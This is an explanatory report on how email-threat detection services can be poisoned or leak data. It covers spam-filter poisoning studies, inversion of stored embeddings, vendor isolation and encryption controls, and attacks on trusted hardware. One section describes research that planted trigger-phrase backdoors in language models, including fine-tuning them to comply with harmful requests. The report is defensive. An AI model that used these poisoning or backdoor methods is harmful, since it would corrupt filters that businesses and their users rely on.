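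Nelson and colleagues studied an attacker with very little power, who could write the body of an email but not choose its headers. The filter always learned these emails as spam. That label was correct, so careful labelling wouldn't have stopped the attack. It worked because the emails were full of ordinary words, which the filter then began to associate with spam.

In the broad version, each attack email contained a whole dictionary. One such dictionary held 90,000 common words from online discussion groups. When emails containing it made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. Most users would have switched the filter off, which would let all the spam through. But at 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained 6.4 times as much text as all the original mail, so a vendor that checked the size of its training examples would probably have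 noticed.

The targeted version is more worrying for a business. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The contractor sends spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the competitor, its products and its staff. In one test, the researchers added 300 attack emails to a set of 5,000. Guessing 30% of the words in the target email changed the verdict on 60% of the targets.

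In *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated both kinds of attack on a much newer filter, built on BERT. They used text messages rather than email, and collected their spam from social media posts complaining about it. An attacker could poison this collection by posting false complaints.

The broad attack had little effect. When false reports made up as much as 5% of the spam examples, the filter's recall (the share of spam it catches) fell from 99.53% to 97.93% at worst. The share of innocent messages it blocked hardly changed until false reports reached about half of the spam examples.

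The targeted attack worked far better. Li and colleagues inserted a well-known brand name into innocent messages and reported them as spam. With only 1% of the spam examples poisoned, the filter blocked up to 54% of other innocent messages containing the name. Above 15%, it blocked nearly all of them. Inserting the name into real spam also worked, and a person checking those labels would find nothing wrong because they are correct. The researchers used tweets in place of innocent text messages, so the exact percentages may not apply to business mail.

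The two studies tested filters of different ages and used messages of different lengths. Nelson and colleagues packed each email with tens of thousands of words, while Li and colleagues used ordinary short posts for their broad attack. But in both studies, an attacker could block one company's messages without obviously damaging the rest of the filter.

An attacker who wants malicious mail delivered needs the opposite error, in which the model classifies that mail as legitimate. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites research in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly reduced detection. The small broad effect in SpamDam therefore gives little reassurance about false "not spam" reports, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

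### One supplier's name

A single name can be an easy target. Suppose a word-counting filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the supplier's name appears in 1 of the spam messages (0.1%) and 50 of the legitimate ones (5%). The name's spam-to-legitimate ratio is 0.1% ÷ 5% = 0.02. Any ratio below 1 counts in a message's favour, and one this low makes the name a strong sign of legitimate mail.

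An attacker sends 200 spam messages that contain the supplier's name, and the filter learns them as spam. The name now appears in 201 of 1,200 spam messages, or 16.75%, and the ratio rises to 3.35. The filter now treats the name as a sign of spam, so the clerk may stop seeing the supplier's real invoices.

This toy filter overstates the danger to a large service, partly because the attacker supplied a sixth of the spam the filter learned from. The table compares it with a filter trained on a million spam messages and a million legitimate ones.

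| Training set | Name in spam before | Name in legitimate mail | Name in spam after 200 planted messages | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy filter | 1 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 201 of 1,200 | 0.02 | 3.35 |
| Large filter, common name | 1,000 of 1,000,000 | 50,000 of 1,000,000 | 1,200 of 1,000,200 | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| Large filter, rare name | 1 of 1,000,000 | 50 of 1,000,000 | 201 of 1,000,200 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

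The 200 messages barely affect what the filter learns about a common name. But if the name belongs to a small supplier that few customers deal with, they outnumber all the other training messages that mention it, however large the full training set is.

A modern service evaluates the name together with the sender's domain, past correspondence and links, so it can learn that the name is suspicious only in mail from unfamiliar servers. It may also group the 200 messages as one campaign and count them once. A rare name alone should then have much less influence than in the toy filter, though a service that relies heavily on wording could still make the same mistake.

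### Do large language models dilute the poison?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that vast training data does not stop a few bad examples from corrupting a large model. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numerical settings a model learns), and planted documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

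Planting 250 documents worked on models of every size tested, even though the largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Planting 100 documents didn't work. The researchers also used fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task, to teach a model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. There too, the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

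The result is relevant to vendors because they can fine-tune a general language model into an email classifier. But Souly and colleagues didn't test email classifiers, and their attacker could write both the text the model read and the answer it was trained to give. A stranger who sends an email controls only the text, and needs a false report or a wrong automatic label to control the answer. So 250 is not an estimate of how many emails it would take to poison a filter.

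Tang and Li also describe a "data poisoning" test on their spam filters, but they trained each filter on one public collection and tested it on another. Poor results would mean that the filter performs poorly on unfamiliar mail, but wouldn't show what happens when someone plants examples in the training data.

### A supplier who changes slowly

A fraudster who has hijacked a supplier's account could try to poison the model of normal correspondence. Suppose the service warns the clerk about any address that has appeared in fewer than five earlier messages from the supplier. The fraudster wants to move the conversation to an address whose mail the real supplier can't see. An invoice that introduced both this address and new bank details would look suspicious.

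Suppose a fraudster spends a few weeks answering routine questions, copying in a new address as that of a colleague in accounts. The fraudster doesn't ask for money in any of these messages. By the sixth message, the service no longer treats the address as new. The fraudster then uses it to send an invoice with different bank details, and the service no longer gives one of the warnings that might have stopped the payment.

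This hypothetical example depends on a very simple rule. A real model would consider more features, such as writing style and login location, and the fraudster would have to shift several of them. Waiting is also risky, because the supplier may notice the strange messages and recover the account. But a patient fraudster can read the old correspondence and imitate it, and a model that adapts quickly to legitimate changes in the supplier's behavior will also adapt quickly to changes the fraudster introduces.

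A service can reduce the risk by comparing each message with two records, one of recent habits and one that changes only over many months. The new address might match recent habits but still look unusual against the slower record. The service should treat a bank account number as normal only after the customer confirms it by phone or through its payment system, however many emails have mentioned it. If the supplier later reports a hijacking, the service can also discard whatever it learned from that account after the break-in.

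### Which defences work against poisoning?

Weighting reporters by reliability limits the damage from careless users and newly created accounts. If graders have agreed with the clerk's last 50 reports, the service can give the next one more weight than a new user's first. But an attacker can build a good record with easy, accurate reports, or take over the clerk's account, and then misuse that trust. The service should cap this weight and shouldn't let even a trusted reporter clear a message that other detectors flag as dangerous. Reporter weights don't help against spam sent to a decoy address, because nobody reports it.

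Limiting each source's influence directly reduces how many planted examples count. In the toy filter, counting the 200 planted messages as one would leave the supplier's name in 2 of 1,001 spam messages, and the ratio would be only 0.04. SpamDam's figures suggest that such limits needn't exclude many honest reports, since its 76,577 spam messages came from 60,941 accounts, an average of about 1.3 each. With a limit of two per account, an attacker with 300 accounts could supply 600 messages, less than 1% of the collection.

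Deciding what counts as one source is difficult because an attacker can register many domains, vary the wording of messages and even subscribe to the service as a customer. The vendor needs separate limits for accounts, domains, customers and groups of similar messages. It should also require evidence from several unrelated customers before a report changes verdicts for everyone.

A clean test set of carefully checked messages that the model never trains on is good at catching broad damage. Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without each suspect message, then compared the results on mail with known labels. The test caught every dictionary-attack email without flagging any ordinary spam, but it failed on targeted attacks, because a message aimed at one future bid has little effect on how the filter classifies the test set.

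A vendor can test how each new model treats particular senders, for example by checking that it still accepts ordinary invoices from a customer's regular suppliers. This would protect small suppliers better than the list of brand names SpamDam suggests, which would probably cover only famous companies. But the vendor would have to keep real invoices or produce convincing imitations.

*SAGE* (2026) notes that inspecting labels would immediately expose a false label but can miss an attack whose examples are all labeled correctly. The vendor therefore also has to look for unusual groups of examples, such as a sudden rise in spam that mentions one supplier.

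Delayed learning gives the vendor time to find such groups and users time to correct mistaken reports. It also makes the filter slower to recognise new attacks and conflicts with frequent updating, which is one of the defences against copying. Proofpoint said it updated its spam rules every five minutes, which can make a copied model out of date almost at once. A vendor can let a confirmed attack make the filter stricter within minutes, but wait days before letting new evidence make it more lenient. The fast updates still need limits, or an attacker could use them to get a supplier's email blocked.

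Proofpoint currently uses several of these defences. In a June 2026 document, Proofpoint (2026) states that it runs each new model on live mail alongside the old one, without letting the new one affect delivery. A person has to approve the switch, and the company keeps earlier versions so that it can go back. It also evaluates its models against errors that analysts have confirmed. It was still working on improvements that included automated checks for anomalies in training data and automatic tracking of where the data came from. These are the company's own statements, and it doesn't publish its training methods.

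A vendor that has kept a version of the model from before the attack can roll back to it quickly, but if the planted messages are still in the training data, the next version will learn from them again. Training on more clean data may not be enough either. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, it weakened the planted behaviour only slowly, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been mixed in. It is safer to find and remove the planted messages and retrain from an earlier version, but this is possible only if the vendor recorded where each training example came from.

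## How can stored email and trained models leak without a break-in?

Private email can leak through a detection service's normal operation. The service may send a link to a public scanning site, upload a file to its vendor, or keep data derived from a message the customer has deleted. A model trained on the mail may also reveal some of it.

### Links on public scanning sites

Security tools often check a link by submitting it to an outside site. One such site, urlscan.io, opens the link, takes a screenshot and saves the page. Whoever submits the link chooses whether the result is public. Positive Security's *urlscan.io's SOAR spot* (2022) reports that anyone could search the public results without an account and find, among other things, password reset pages, PayPal invoices, shared documents and requests to sign contracts. Many of these pages are protected only by a long, unguessable address,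 so anyone who finds the address in the results can open the page.

Positive Security suspected that security tools were automatically submitting links from private email. In July 2022, it emailed a unique test link to each of 23 people whose addresses had appeared in the public scan results. Nine of the links turned up as public scans, most of them almost immediately. In a second batch of 24 emails, 12 did. The combined rate of 21 out of 47 is not an estimate for companies in general, because the test included only people whose addresses had already leaked. But an attacker could easily pick out exposed people, request a password reset for one of them at another website, and collect the reset link from the public results.

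Many of the scans came from tools that automate a security team's routine work, such as extracting every link from incoming mail and having it checked. One employer traced its leak to a workflow it had misconfigured. Others may have done nothing wrong, because an add-on for Palo Alto Networks' automation product had a bug that made scans public even when the customer's settings should have prevented this. A fix came out in May 2022.

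After the report, urlscan.io contacted customers who submitted many public scans, made the default setting more visible, and let teams limit how public their scans could be. It also began regularly deleting results that matched the sensitive searches. Its chief executive welcomed the research, according to The Daily Swig's *Public listings have made sensitive data searchable due to misconfigured third-party services*. The site's middle setting, "unlisted", still lets vetted researchers and security companies see a scan, so only "private" is suitable for links from email.

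Nobody seems to have repeated the test since, but a leak in April 2025 exposed more than 1,700 company documents. Pandagle (2025), in *Over 1700 Corporate Documents from Hundreds of Companies Sent for Malware Analysis*, reports that Microsoft Defender XDR wrongly flagged links to documents in Adobe's cloud as malicious. People who wanted a second opinion submitted the documents to ANY.RUN, a malware sandbox whose free plan makes every analysis public. ANY.RUN then made those analyses private, but BornCity notes that users kept posting confidential files.

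A vendor can avoid the automatic leaks by opening links in its own sandbox, or by using an account that can't create public scans. The 2025 leak is harder to prevent because the people involved acted on their own. It would help to give employees a private place to check a suspicious file before they look for a free one.

### The classified files Kaspersky collected

Security products also upload suspicious files to their vendors. The best-known dispute over this concerns antivirus software from the Moscow-based company Kaspersky. An email-threat detection service that collects attachments raises the same questions.

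In October 2017, The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers working for the Russian government appeared to have used Kaspersky's software to find classified files belonging to a worker at the US National Security Agency (NSA). The New York Times then reported that Israeli officials had alerted the United States (Fortune, 2017).

Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* gives the company's version of events. In 2014, Kaspersky was hunting for malware from the Equation Group, which researchers have linked to the NSA. Its software found some in a compressed archive on a home computer in the Baltimore area and automatically uploaded the whole archive. An analyst opened it and found source code and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst told the chief executive, who ordered the archive deleted. Kaspersky kept the malware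 samples and some metadata.

Kaspersky found no sign that the files had left its network. It also found that the computer's owner had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office containing a backdoor, apparently after switching the antivirus off, so other intruders could have taken the files directly. Kaspersky searched its detection rules and found none that looked for classification markings. The analysts on the investigation were not of Russian origin and worked outside Russia, but they worked for Kaspersky, and outsiders can't check the most important finding.

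Even if this account is true, the software took four confidential documents that had triggered no alarm, only because they were in the same archive as malware. An email service that uploads whole archives would likewise upload twenty genuine contracts if they were in a ZIP file with one infected spreadsheet.

In its *Final Determination* (2024), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security banned Kaspersky's products from the US market because of what Russia could make the company do. Its case doesn't depend on what happened in 2014. Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the country's security service, and Kaspersky did not dispute this. The bureau concluded that Russia could use the software to collect sensitive data, install malware or withhold updates from chosen customers.

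Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia could see only data that was aggregated or not attributable to a particular person. The department answered that the company's leaders could change this internal policy at will, and that the software's licence listed device identifiers and location among the data the software collected. Threat data from North American users was already on servers in Switzerland, but this didn't satisfy the department because employees in Russia could still reach the company's systems.

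The ban stopped new sales on July 20, 2024, and stopped updates and data collection on September 29. It exempted purely informational services such as training. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the ban the first action of its kind. In late October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered that products made by Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm, be removed from federal systems. *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connects that order to long-standing concern about the firm's Russian ties.

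Someone choosing an email service can take one useful point from the government's argument. A server's location does little to protect the data if staff or a parent company elsewhere can reach it. This applies to other countries too. American courts can order US vendors to hand over data they hold abroad, which may matter more to a foreign ministry than to the accounts clerk's employer.

### What remains after deletion

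When the clerk deletes an email, or its retention period ends, the service may still hold things it made from that email.

| What remains | What it may reveal | How the vendor can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Who wrote to whom, when, and often the subject line | Let the logs expire |
| Extracted features | Habits, such as the address a supplier normally uses | Rebuild the profile without the message |
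| Embeddings | The topic, names and sometimes the exact wording | Erase them from the disk, or destroy the key that decrypts them |
| Labelled samples | The full text of a reported message | Find and delete every copy in the training data |
| Model weights | Traces of training text, especially repeated text | Retrain without the message |

Backups can keep any of these longer. A vendor's stated retention limit may cover only the message itself, so a buyer should ask about each row separately.

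An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a model computes from a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a detection service could use embeddings to notice that a new email resembles a known scam even though the wording has changed. The numbers are meaningless to a human reader, so people may mistakenly treat them as anonymous.

### Turning embeddings back into text

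Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered much of the original text from such lists. Suppose an attacker has an embedding *e* and can run the embedding model φ on any text. The attacker looks for the text x̂ whose embedding points in the direction closest to *e*:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Trying every possible text would take far too long, so Morris and colleagues trained one model to guess the text and another to correct the guess. The second model rewrites the guess up to 50 times, each time trying to bring its embedding closer to the target embedding. The method recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. On clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, it recovered 89% of patients' full names, which were invented names that other researchers had inserted.

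Two later methods make the attack easier. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't have to be retrained for each embedding model. In a test on internal emails from Enron, a defunct energy company, it took about 30 seconds per email. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works without access to the embedding model. Its software learns to translate a large collection of unknown embeddings into those of a familiar model, and an attacker can then extract information from the translations. In one test, 50,000 unknown embeddings were enough for a good translation but 10,000 were not. A vendor that stored one embedding per email could easily have 50,000.

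*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the 2023 method to newer commercial models, with only five rounds of correction.

| Test | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92% recovered exactly |
| Morris and colleagues, on an OpenAI model | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8% recovered exactly |
| Zhang and colleagues | Enron emails, first 32 tokens | Some information leaked from 82–92% |
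| Jha and colleagues | 50 Enron emails | Some information leaked from up to 80% |
| Elaasar and Lopes, on a newer OpenAI model | Health questions and requests, 60–80 characters | 47.4% recovered exactly |
| Elaasar and Lopes, on the same model | General requests, 60–80 characters | 24.5% recovered exactly |

The results for Enron emails sound worse than they are, because a reconstruction only had to give away some information about the original, as decided by an AI judge, to count. But some reconstructions would be useful to a spy. The attack by Zhang and colleagues reconstructed an email congratulating someone on a promotion to managing director as garbled text that still mentioned the promotion and "MD".

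Exact recovery becomes much harder as the text gets longer. From a single embedding of a whole email, an attacker will probably learn the subject and some names but not the full wording. The attacker has a much better chance of recovering the wording if the service stores a separate embedding for each sentence. Stock phrases may also help, which is one possible reason the health questions were the easiest to recover. Invoices are full of stock phrases too, but their valuable parts are the amounts and account numbers, and Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often numbers were recovered correctly.

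Adding random noise to stored embeddings doesn't reliably protect them. Morris and colleagues found that a little noise ruined their reconstructions while barely affecting search. But the method of Zhang and colleagues still worked with the same amount of noise, and noise strong enough to hinder it made the embeddings useless for search. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) mentions further attacks that need only a substitute model or a few leaked pairs of text and embedding. A vendor should therefore protect embeddings as carefully as the emails they came from.

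Deleting embeddings can be harder than it looks. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 embeddings in each of three widely used databases and deleted 500. In ChromaDB, the deleted entries no longer appeared in searches, but all 500 were still in the file on disk. The type of index they tested in FAISS had no delete function. Weaviate's files grew after the deletion, which suggests that it kept the data too, although the researchers couldn't extract it.

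Someone with a copy of the raw files, perhaps from an old backup, could then try to recover the text. The attack recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, whose shorthand was unlike the text it had been trained on. Business email is probably more like the biographies than the notes.

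Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when a customer asks for deletion. This reduced recovery to zero and took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 entries. It works only if the key can't be recovered, and they found that an ordinary deletion in SQLite, a common database, can leave the key recoverable too.

### What a trained model can repeat

A language model can memorise parts of its training text, and a user can sometimes get it to reproduce them. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and check whether it continues with the next 50 exactly.

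Estimates of how much training text models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). These are averages for particular models and extraction methods, so they don't give the odds for any one email. Models memorise more when they are larger or see the same text repeatedly, according to earlier work summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long, nearly word-for-word passages from commercial models. Famous books probably appear many times in training data, while a private email may appear only once. But a single appearance doesn't guarantee safety, because the hundreds of passages that researchers extracted in early experiments included rare and sensitive ones.

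A model can also produce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that Llama 2 13B passed one extraction test on a famous hockey quotation. It also passed on a similar remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended, because the remark was predictable. Similarly, a model that completes "please find attached our invoice" has revealed nothing, but one that supplies a particular supplier's account number almost certainly has. Anyone testing a vendor's model for leaks should also test it on similar emails that it never saw.

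These findings matter most when a vendor trains a generative model on customers' email and the model returns text to users, as an assistant that explains verdicts would. They apply only partly to a classifier that outputs a score.

An outsider can't prompt such a classifier to continue a sentence, so the extraction test doesn't apply. Embedding inversion doesn't either, because a single score holds far less information than the hundreds of numbers in an embedding. The remaining risk is membership inference, working out whether a particular message was in the training data. Models are often more confident about examples they have trained on, so an unusually confident score is a clue. The attacker must already have the message, or a good guess at it, and would learn only that the vendor had trained on it. That could still confirm that two companies were corresponding about a merger. Returning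 a coarse verdict instead of a precise score makes membership inference harder, as it does model extraction.

Someone who obtains the classifier's files can learn more. A simple word-counting filter stores its vocabulary, which may include the names of customers and suppliers. A classifier built from a language model may contain memorised text in its weights. Many classifiers also compute an embedding before producing a score, so a vendor that logs that embedding creates the same risk as one that stores embeddings deliberately.

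### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example. Let D be a set of training messages and D′ the same set with one message added or removed. Let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and S any set of models it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

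**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ**

The message can therefore change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy.

Suppose δ is zero and an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the clerk's email was in the training data. However the observer examines the finished model, Bayes' rule implies that the odds that it was can rise from 1 to at most e^ε, which is a probability of at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε).

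| ε | Highest possible certainty that the email was in the training data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

The guarantee leaves the observer in real doubt at ε = 1 but allows near certainty at ε = 8, although a real attack may achieve far less than the limit. Customers learn very little from a vendor's claim of "differential privacy" if it omits both ε and what counts as one example.

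To get the guarantee, the vendor usually limits how much any single message can change the model's settings at each training step, then adds random noise. This also helps against poisoning by limiting the influence of a planted message. But it makes the model slower to learn from rare examples, such as the first few emails of a new scam. A vendor might reasonably use this method for a model that learns from everyone's ordinary mail, but not for a list of confirmed malicious links.

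The definition above protects a single message, but business correspondence comes in threads. Suppose the clerk and the supplier exchange eight emails about a disputed invoice. Removing one email can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all eight can change them by up to e^(8ε). With ε = 1 for each message, the thread is protected only at ε = 8, and the observer's maximum certainty rises from 73% to 99.97%.

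Each new email in a thread often quotes everything below it, so the supplier's account number may appear in all eight messages, and this repetition makes memorisation more likely. The vendor can remove quoted text before training. It can also define the protected unit for differential privacy as a whole thread, mailbox or customer, but must then add more noise for the same ε. Differential privacy covers only what the model reveals, and the original email may still be in a folder of labelled samples.

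### What vendors promise about training

Vendors' descriptions of how they use customers' mail are hard to compare. Proofpoint's promise varies by type of model, Microsoft explains what happens to a reported email, and Darktrace describes a system that keeps learning from everyday habits.

Proofpoint refuses to train generative models on customer data, which reduces the risk that a model will reproduce someone's mail. But its classifiers still learn from confirmed malicious messages, which can contain private content. If a fraudster hijacks a supplier's account and replies in an existing thread, the malicious message may quote months of genuine correspondence. Microsoft's process has the same problem, and it also sends graders people's mistaken reports of harmless mail. A system like Darktrace's has to learn from harmless mail, so customers need to know whether what it learns stays in their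 own model or also improves a shared one.

A vendor that promises not to train on the clerk's invoice could still send the full text to another company's model for a verdict. With Cisco's fraud classifier, for example, the exposure depends on who runs the large language model and what they keep. The customer should ask who the provider is, how long it stores the text, whether its staff can read it and whether it may train on it. Under EU data protection law, a vendor that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation before it brings in another company to process that data, so European customers should be able to get at least the provider's name.

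The wording also needs to be in the contract, because any vendor can change a promise that exists only on its website. The US government dismissed Kaspersky's assurances partly because the company could rewrite its own policies.

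## Which controls protect the vendor's pipeline and data?

Contract terms bind the vendor, but customers depend on technical controls to stop an intruder, a curious employee or a faulty update. Most of these controls run inside the vendor's systems, and vendors differ a great deal in how much they let customers check them.

### Keeping customers' mail apart

The cheapest way for a cloud service to separate its customers' data is to store it all together and label each record by customer. Trend Micro attaches a "Customer ID" to data as it enters its email security service. The software that fetches the data must supply an ID and can search only one customer's records at a time. Trend Micro says there is "no way for a malicious actor to pass the wrong customer ID" because the application chooses the ID.

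Separating customers' mail by ID in the application should stop one customer from reading another's through the console, as long as the application always picks the right ID. It doesn't stop an intruder who reaches the database by another route. A buyer can ask whether testers have tried to read one test account's mail from another, and whether the database also enforces the separation.

Material Security, which sells an API-integrated service, offers a stronger option. *Material’s Single-Tenant Model for Enhanced Data Privacy and Customization* (2024) describes giving a customer its own Google Cloud project, which holds both the application and the customer's data and has separate servers, databases and access rights. An intruder who took over one customer's servers through a parser flaw would find only that customer's mail there.

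According to Material Security's *Material is Secure by Design in Practice* (2024), these customers can also have "Owner" rights over their project, which let them add their own monitoring and watch how the software handles their data. This gives them much better evidence than a written assurance.

Sublime Security lets some customers run its product in their own cloud account. *Security at Sublime* says the company supplies updates but "can never access your data". According to Sublime's *Installation Options*, the option is open only to customers the company has authorised, and only on Amazon's cloud. If the customer allows it, the software still sends error logs, processing times and similar data to Datadog, an outside monitoring company. Sublime's *Metrics Collection in Self-Hosted Deployments* states that this data excludes message text and email metadata. A customer that doesn't want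 to rely on that statement can switch the reporting off and check the outgoing traffic, since it controls the network.

Separate projects don't help much if one stolen credential opens every customer's mailboxes, as the certificate in the Mimecast case could have done. A buyer should ask whether each project has its own key for connecting to Microsoft or Google. Material's central deployment system also installs releases in every project and reverses any manual change. That would undo an intruder's tampering in one project, but an intruder who controlled the central system could change every project at once. Sublime's promise likewise holds only if no one has tampered with the updates it supplies.

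### Encryption and customer-held keys

Encryption protects mail in transit and on disk. Trend Micro uses TLS 1.2 for connections, but four of the eight encryption options it lists lack forward secrecy. If a connection uses one of those four, someone who records the traffic and later steals the server's private key can decrypt the recording. A customer can test a public server from outside to see which options it accepts.

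Trend Micro and Abnormal both encrypt stored data, and Abnormal's encryption covers its database backups. A thief who copies an encrypted backup without the key can't read it. But the running service has to decrypt the data to use it, so an intruder who controls the service can usually read it too.

Some customers ask to hold their own encryption keys. Microsoft's Customer Key lets an organisation supply the root keys that protect its stored data, but the organisation also authorises Microsoft 365 to use those keys for services such as malware and spam filtering. Microsoft says the feature isn't designed to keep its staff out. Microsoft also holds a spare key, called the availability key. If the customer leaves and revokes its own keys, Microsoft deletes the spare, which makes the stored data permanently unreadable. Customer Key therefore helps customers meet regulations and make their data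 unreadable when they leave, but it does little against an intruder in the running system.

Encrypting mail with a key that only the customer can use would keep it secret, but would also prevent the detector from reading it. Microsoft suggests this arrangement for perhaps 1% or 2% of an organisation's information, and warns that it blocks cloud scanning for malware.

### Processing mail in isolated hardware

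During a scan, an email's plain text is in the server's memory. Trend Micro says its service holds mail there temporarily and then deletes it. Until then, whoever controls the cloud host's software can normally read it.

A vendor that analyses email on rented processors could use a trusted execution environment, which is meant to keep the text from the company that owns the processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never has, and detects tampering. Nvidia extends this protection to graphics processors, which run most large language models, so prompts, answers and the model's weights stay protected while the model is working.

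The vendor can check what is running in the protected area through attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report of the software. If the report matches the expected values, the vendor's systems release the data. Vendors could let customers do the same check. Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is free of flaws. An attachment that exploits the parser would run code inside the protected area and could read any mail there, so the vendor still has to isolate the parser.

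Researchers have also broken the hardware protection several times, and some of the attacks require physical access. TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, intercepts the connection between a processor and its memory. Its discoverers told SecurityWeek that it works on the latest Intel and AMD designs and defeats attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. AMD plans no fix because it considers physical attacks outside what the product is meant to resist, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). DDRop requires control of the server's software and brief access to the machine, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (September 2026). KU Leuven, whose researchers found a similar attack, points out that data-centre maintenance staff could provide such access.

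Attacks that need only software are more worrying, since a dishonest cloud administrator could carry them out remotely. Fabricked, disclosed by ETH Zurich researchers in April 2026, lets a malicious host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD has issued firmware updates for it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracts a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors. The processor derives its attestation key from that secret, so an attacker who extracts the secret could make an outdated machine look fully updated.

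These attacks require control of the host or access to the building, which are far harder to get than the ability to send an email. Isolated hardware is therefore a worthwhile extra barrier against the cloud host, though a customer worried about a hostile government shouldn't rely on it. Trend Micro, Material and Abnormal don't mention it in their security documents. A vendor that offers it should be able to name its processors and firmware versions and show customers how to verify the attestation.

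### Keeping less mail

Short retention protects mail even when the other controls fail, because an intruder can't copy what the vendor has already erased. Abnormal AI says in its *Product Privacy Guide* (2025) that it keeps the content only of emails it judges malicious. The stored content still includes harmless emails it misjudges and malicious replies that quote a genuine conversation. Abnormal discloses its retention periods only under a non-disclosure agreement, which makes them harder to compare with those of other vendors.

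When Abnormal AI stopped storing the bodies of misdirected emails, it also started keeping their metadata longer, for 180 days. Its *Updated Data Privacy & Retention* (2026) gives better training and evaluation of detection models as one reason for the longer retention.

Backups can keep data past the stated retention period. Trend Micro destroys its daily database backups after 30 days, so a record that a customer deletes today could survive for another month. When a customer's licence expires, Trend Micro waits through a grace period of at least 30 days and a further 30-day lock before deleting the data. With backups, some of that data could last about 90 days after expiry. Buyers should ask when the last copy will be deleted and request written confirmation when they leave.

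### When the vendor's staff open a message

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets a customer veto support engineers' access to its content. An engineer who needs access submits a request, and a Microsoft manager reviews it. If the manager agrees, Microsoft emails an approver at the customer, who has 12 hours to approve the request before it expires. Once the customer approves, the engineer gets access for at most four hours, and the customer can look up the engineer's actions in its own audit log. The notification contains no sign-in link, a sensible precaution because a fraudster could easily imitate the email.

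Microsoft's list of services covered by Lockbox includes Exchange Online, which hosts the mailboxes, but doesn't mention Defender for Office 365. Customers should ask whether graders need their approval before reading a reported email. Lockbox also doesn't cover legal demands for data. Directions on Microsoft (2026) adds that the version for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, may not send an approval request in an emergency or when an engineer sees customer data by accident. This affects customers of any vendor that runs its service on Azure.

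Material employees' accounts normally can't reach systems containing customer data. To investigate a fault, an employee must give a business reason and get approval for temporary access. Material keeps cloud audit logs that can't be altered for 400 days, and customers with their own projects can inspect the whole platform. Trend Micro also records access to its systems, but customers can't see those logs.

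Approval rules make it harder for an intruder to use a hijacked staff account. But they don't cover the detection software, which reads every message automatically, so an intruder who can change that software can get at the messages without approval.

### Changes to code, rules and models

Abnormal requires a second programmer to review production code. At Material, even a change to which version a customer's project runs goes through GitHub as a proposal that colleagues can examine. Review makes it harder for a single dishonest employee or stolen account to alter the service if the reviewer is careful, but Todoist's AI reviewer let an intruder's changes through.

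After the review, the vendor signs the finished release with a private key, and each server or appliance rejects any update without a valid signature. This stops someone from replacing the update on its way to the customer, but not from altering it before the vendor signs it. The version of Orion that let intruders into Mimecast had a genuine SolarWinds signature. Buyers should also ask whether the vendor signs detection rules and model files, since changing either can make the service miss an attack.

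Trend Micro scans its code for third-party components with known vulnerabilities. Such a scan wouldn't have found SUNBURST before someone reported it. If a vendor builds its classifier on a downloaded language model, that model is also a third-party component, but a scan for known software flaws is unlikely to reveal whether someone has poisoned it.

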